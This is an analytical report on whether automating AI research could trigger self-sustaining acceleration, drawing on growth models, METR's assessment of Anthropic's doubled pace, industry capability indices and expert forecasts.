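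Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". One spurt might lead to another, since the neglected process would now use nearly all of the computing power and be by far the most valuable thing to improve. It might also offer some easy gains if few people had worked on it before, but AI would have to become able to find them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. The spurts would then start with the improvements that take the fewest resources to test and end with those that take the most.

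Running more copies of the same AI might not help with the neglected parts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. The paper criticizes the usual model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, more efficient software would increase the supply of AI labour without making it useful for the hardest tasks.

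### Fast progress only where answers are easy to check

Software efficiency could also keep accelerating while most of what people want from AI does not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The same condition applies, except that pass-through now means how much a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities.

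For example, suppose feedback is 1.1, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7 percent with every doubling. If pass-through falls by 13 percent with every doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7 percent each time. The AI would break records for training small models more and more often, while its progress in managing a company or running a hospital slowed.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a fall in difficulty could end because current methods may fail at tasks without a clear way to score the results, even with unlimited computing power. Some measures would also exaggerate progress. If an AI goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and then one in 10,000, the average time between mistakes rises tenfold at each step, but the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

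Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is oversimplified. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which would matter a great deal to the economy, and progress could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. The division also depends on the assumption that checkable skills are enough to improve algorithms. If research judgement lags, the acceleration in efficiency would slow too.

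### Simulating how far software could go

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how long a software intelligence explosion would last in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the moment when an AI developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's chips stay fixed, and people do not pause the work for safety or any other reason. Davidson and Houlden then ran the growth model many times with different values for three main inputs:

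| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes mostly from researchers' guesses. Five researchers' answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 times because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

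To get their median for r, Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 for image recognition that Eth and Davidson used, and similar adjustments raise it to about 3. They then reduce it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger systems, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation. The result is sensitive to every step. For example, they double r to allow for more capable AI. That factor of 2 is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7, the final r would be about 1, and progress would no longer accelerate.

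The distance to the limits is the least certain input. A person learns over a lifetime with roughly 10^24 calculations, while Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first complete AI researcher will take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore allow a 10^4-fold gain in efficiency, which they widen to a range of 10^2 to 10^6. They estimate that the best possible learning would be a further 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning.

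Much of this second factor comes from the idea that the brain gets too little data for its size. It has about 100 trillion connections, but at one piece of information a second, it would take in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, more data could make learning up to 100,000 times as efficient, but nobody knows whether it does. The sizes of the remaining gains, from better teaching material, better learning algorithms and better communication between AIs, are mostly guesses. Even the low end of the total range requires a millionfold gain, whereas the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examined was a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, when computing power was growing rapidly.

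In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured logarithmically, when software has improved about 70-fold. Progress then slows. If r started at 2.4, progress would accelerate for 58 percent of the distance. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption that r falls steadily could easily be very wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until software is close to its limits.

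The simulated probabilities are:

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, half of it from software and half from more computing power. Only software improves in the simulation, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before on average, and making ten years of progress requires it to improve twenty times as fast.

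The initial jump therefore explains most of the result for compressing three years of progress into one. A constant eightfold speed-up would produce four years of progress in one. With the median inputs, acceleration adds little, because each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Acceleration matters much more for compressing ten years into one, which would also require software to be far from its limits.

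Davidson and Houlden also tested two versions of their model that are more realistic. In one, developers spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs, and the probabilities hardly change. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before full automation, and the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises to 32 percent. But this second version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

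Davidson and Houlden write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", and the probabilities should not be treated as measurements. The simulation combines labour and experiment compute in a weighted product, so if the two are complements, the probabilities of large gains are too high. But it also assumes that a developer gets no new chips for a year, which is pessimistic.

### Better chips and more of them

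New chips could keep progress going after software had become hard to improve. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops in addition to the software one. AI could help develop better chip technology, and it could help produce more chips. Both would give later AI systems more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a third way for AI to obtain more computing power. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to make the next AI more capable. They point out that this is already happening at individual companies, and that it could accelerate progress even without a large effect on the whole economy.

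Growth can accelerate even if none of these loops is self-sustaining by itself. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in software raises the pace of software improvement by 0.8 percent, which is what the growth model gives if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5. Since r is then only 0.6, software progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose also that 1 percent more computing power raises the pace at which computing power grows by 0.8 percent. If 1 percent more of either also adds 0.3 percent to the other's pace, then a 1 percent rise in both raises the pace of each by 1.1 percent. This is more than 1 percent, so growth in both accelerates, although neither could accelerate alone.

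*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this model to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

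The small share of automation outside software is the most important part of this result, because it means that an r below 1 for software does not rule out long-run acceleration as long as AI is somewhat useful elsewhere. The six-year figure deserves much less weight, since growth can't become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but how quickly that would happen is very uncertain.

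Burtsev finds the same effect between companies. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7, so that either one's gains would die out on their own. If each also gets 0.4 from the other through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs, the combined ratio is 1.1, and gains grow across the two companies together. A company that measured only its own feedback could conclude that self-amplification had not begun when it already had.

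The loops through chips and money are slower than the one through software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades. Even so, the chip industry needed far more research to keep up the pace of Moore's law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that a round of improvement takes seconds for the simplest software around a model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on today's chips.

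These delays limit how quickly gains can build up. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor equal to the ratio in each development cycle, however many researchers work on it. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the gain can grow up to 130-fold in three years. If a cycle takes three years, the gain can grow only 1.5-fold in that time. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because these loops are slower.

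A single company can use new revenue to get more chips faster than the industry as a whole can. A developer whose revenue suddenly tripled could rent chips from cloud providers or outbid its rivals for the next shipment, and have them running within months. If every developer tried this, prices would rise, and the total supply would grow only as quickly as manufacturers could expand production. Software might then improve rapidly for a few months, slow as it approached what the existing chips could support, and speed up again years later when new factories opened.

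## What measurements of AI progress show so far

AI already does part of AI research, so we can compare some of these predictions with real progress. A developer's acceleration is self-sustaining only if its pace of progress would keep rising with the same staff and chips. No leading developer has held either fixed, so even a doubling of the pace at which its models improve wouldn't by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

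### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR had access to models that the public did not, which affected the result. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. One unusually good model could explain that jump, but not the scores of the three more internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

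The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year, and these points, like chess ratings, have no natural unit. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, the real acceleration is smaller.

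According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR gives two more reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. The gains may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't see most of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

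Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the METR report's source and timing. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking as if it is accelerating.

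However, Anthropic also had a reason to report a smaller speed-up. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

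Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, also found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That is compatible with METR's result, since METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's policy, but it is too small to be evidence about the pace of research.

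### How much help a doubling would take

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from a doubled pace of progress how much AI must be helping researchers.

Progress comes from both computing power and software. If growth in computing power did not speed up, software must have improved more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. The required speed-up is three times if software previously supplied half of the progress, and 2.5 times if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

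Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments is no better than before, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra compares this extra labour to researchers living through several days for each day that passes outside, because hiring several times as many people would achieve less.

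Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, leaving harder ones, so the help that doubled the pace at first will no longer be enough a year later. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about 10 times as productive, close to the 12 times that Anthropic employees reported. But she thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and the employees' answers are weak evidence.

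A doubling would also mean very fast software progress. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and supplied half of the progress on the index. If faster software progress alone raised the total pace to 1.9 times its old rate, efficiency would now be growing about 22-fold a year. If r is 1, research effort would have to grow 22-fold a year too. Each year, more staff and chips might triple research effort, so AI would have to multiply it by a further factor of about 7.

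AI's contribution may be growing that quickly. If it isn't, r may be well above 1, or the pace may have risen by much less than 1.9 times. If the pace rose by 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, efficiency would be growing about sevenfold a year, and AI would have to multiply effort by only about 2.4.

METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. That finding would be important evidence against a compute bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR looked for them.

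### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's help falls short of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, at 9 percent per index point instead of 15. The threshold comes from multiplying the links in the loop from better software to more capable AI to more productive research. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × (index points per unit of software progress) × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

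A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency, counted here as one unit of progress, adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is about 1, each point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort also doubles, which is just enough for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last when r is 1. If each point adds less, effort does not keep up with the rising difficulty and progress slows.

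The 9 percent comes from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. The index had risen about 16 points since coding agents appeared, which gives ln(4)/16, or 0.087 per point. The product is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, little more than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

In a note published by METR, two of the people who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The next table shows how much the product depends on the staff's answers and on r.

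| Productivity gain over 16 points | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 2 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 4 times | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

The rows for 1.4 and 2 times use the low and high ends of METR's May survey. With those figures, acceleration would not sustain itself even if r were 3. With the fourfold gain, it would sustain itself if r were at least 1.8, which is well within the range of existing estimates.

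The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes the gain in output per person, while the calculation depends on the gain in total research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, so the row for 2 times applies.

On the other hand, 9 percent may understate the current gain per point, because it is an average since coding agents appeared and the gain has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

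The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in October would not reach the threshold on average. Spread over 16 points, it comes to just over 15 percent per point, but the index had risen further by October, so the average would be lower. The latest gains could be closer to the threshold. If the productivity gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold in the seven months after March, and the index rose at 15 points a year, each point added almost 13 percent. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice that pace, each point added only about 6 percent, because the same gain was spread over twice as many points. Together, the sharp rise in productivity and the doubled pace are therefore weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration than they might seem.

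### Trends across the industry

The industry as a whole shows no such doubling. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. These figures show no clear further acceleration in 2026.

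The acceleration in 2024 came before coding agents, so AI that does AI research can't have caused much of it. Showing that AI has sped up progress therefore requires ruling out other causes, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

The steady industry trend is consistent with METR's finding. Epoch AI's index tracks the best model from any company, and a single developer can improve unusually fast while catching up with the leader or moving ahead of it. METR also included models Anthropic had not released.

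METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Horizons used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing, because developers can increase that share tenfold from 1 percent but not from 30 percent.

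METR's time-horizon measure no longer works well for the strongest models. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for it. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If only a handful of tasks are that long, solving one more can change the estimate a lot. METR could write longer tasks, but it would also have to time skilled people on them, which is slow and expensive when a task takes a month.

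*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The timing is unfortunate because models started to become too capable for the tests to measure well just when any new acceleration should have become visible.

### Success on real research tasks

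The technology writer Ramez Naam is a persistent critic of these trends. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he looked for signs of recursive self-improvement in September and judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports a marked improvement. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows:

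| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at the March success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them.

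In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He thinks evaluators tend to pick tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

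OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. Agents that complete just under half of the tasks lasting two to four hours have a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview months earlier. But his criticism applies more to the level of ability than to its growth, since success on real tasks also rose quickly. The 80 percent standard suits jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences. In research, where someone can check the result and try again, an agent that succeeds half the time may still save a lot of work.

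OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If agents made everyone 4 times as productive, a team could lose 75 percent of its people and still get as much done as it would without agents. A limit of 40 percent implies a gain of only about 1.7 times, which is within the range of METR's May survey. Researchers may have had other reasons to keep their colleagues, but to answer they had to weigh AI against something they value.

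On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do and does not measure how much faster the company's research is going.

### Why a steady trend is ambiguous

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has sped up because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The index's steady trend up to September seems inconsistent with a speed-up, but AI's contribution can grow without changing the trend.

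Suppose r is 1 and research effort has tripled every year, so software efficiency has tripled too. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, this adds about 7 index points a year, and growing computing power adds another 8, for a total of 15. Now suppose developers hire more slowly, so that research effort would only double each year without AI. Software's contribution would then eventually fall to 4.5 points a year. But if AI raises research effort by a further 50 percent each year, effort still triples and the index keeps rising by 15 points a year. Someone looking only at the index would conclude that AI had made no difference.

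The change would be hard to see even if hiring did not slow. The same help from AI would then make research effort grow 4.5-fold a year and eventually raise the trend from 15 points to about 18, but estimates of the recent trend already range from 14 to 16 points.

However, if the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, progress would keep speeding up until something stopped it, and the index would eventually rise above its old trend even if the supply of people and chips grew no faster than before. A steady trend up to September 2026 is therefore some evidence against strong self-sustaining acceleration across the industry, but very little evidence against substantial help from AI.

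The developers could make the question much easier to answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would show how fast research effort was growing without AI's help, and so how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

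### Forecasts of acceleration

In 2025, for a pilot study called *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) how likely the rate of AI progress was to triple by 2029. The experts gave a 20 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent.

More recent forecasts were also lower than the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

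Other forecasters expect AI to take over much more of the research soon. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's index of research automation and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

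Cotra's extrapolation is even faster. She writes that a naive projection implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That projection requires the feedback to keep getting stronger, and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues does not show that it does. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining tasks, which include choosing what to work on, will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

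If Anthropic's pace really has doubled within a year, and other developers follow, the superforecasters' 8 percent estimate looks too low. METR's finding does not prove the 2025 forecasters wrong, however, because they were asked about a tripling by 2029.
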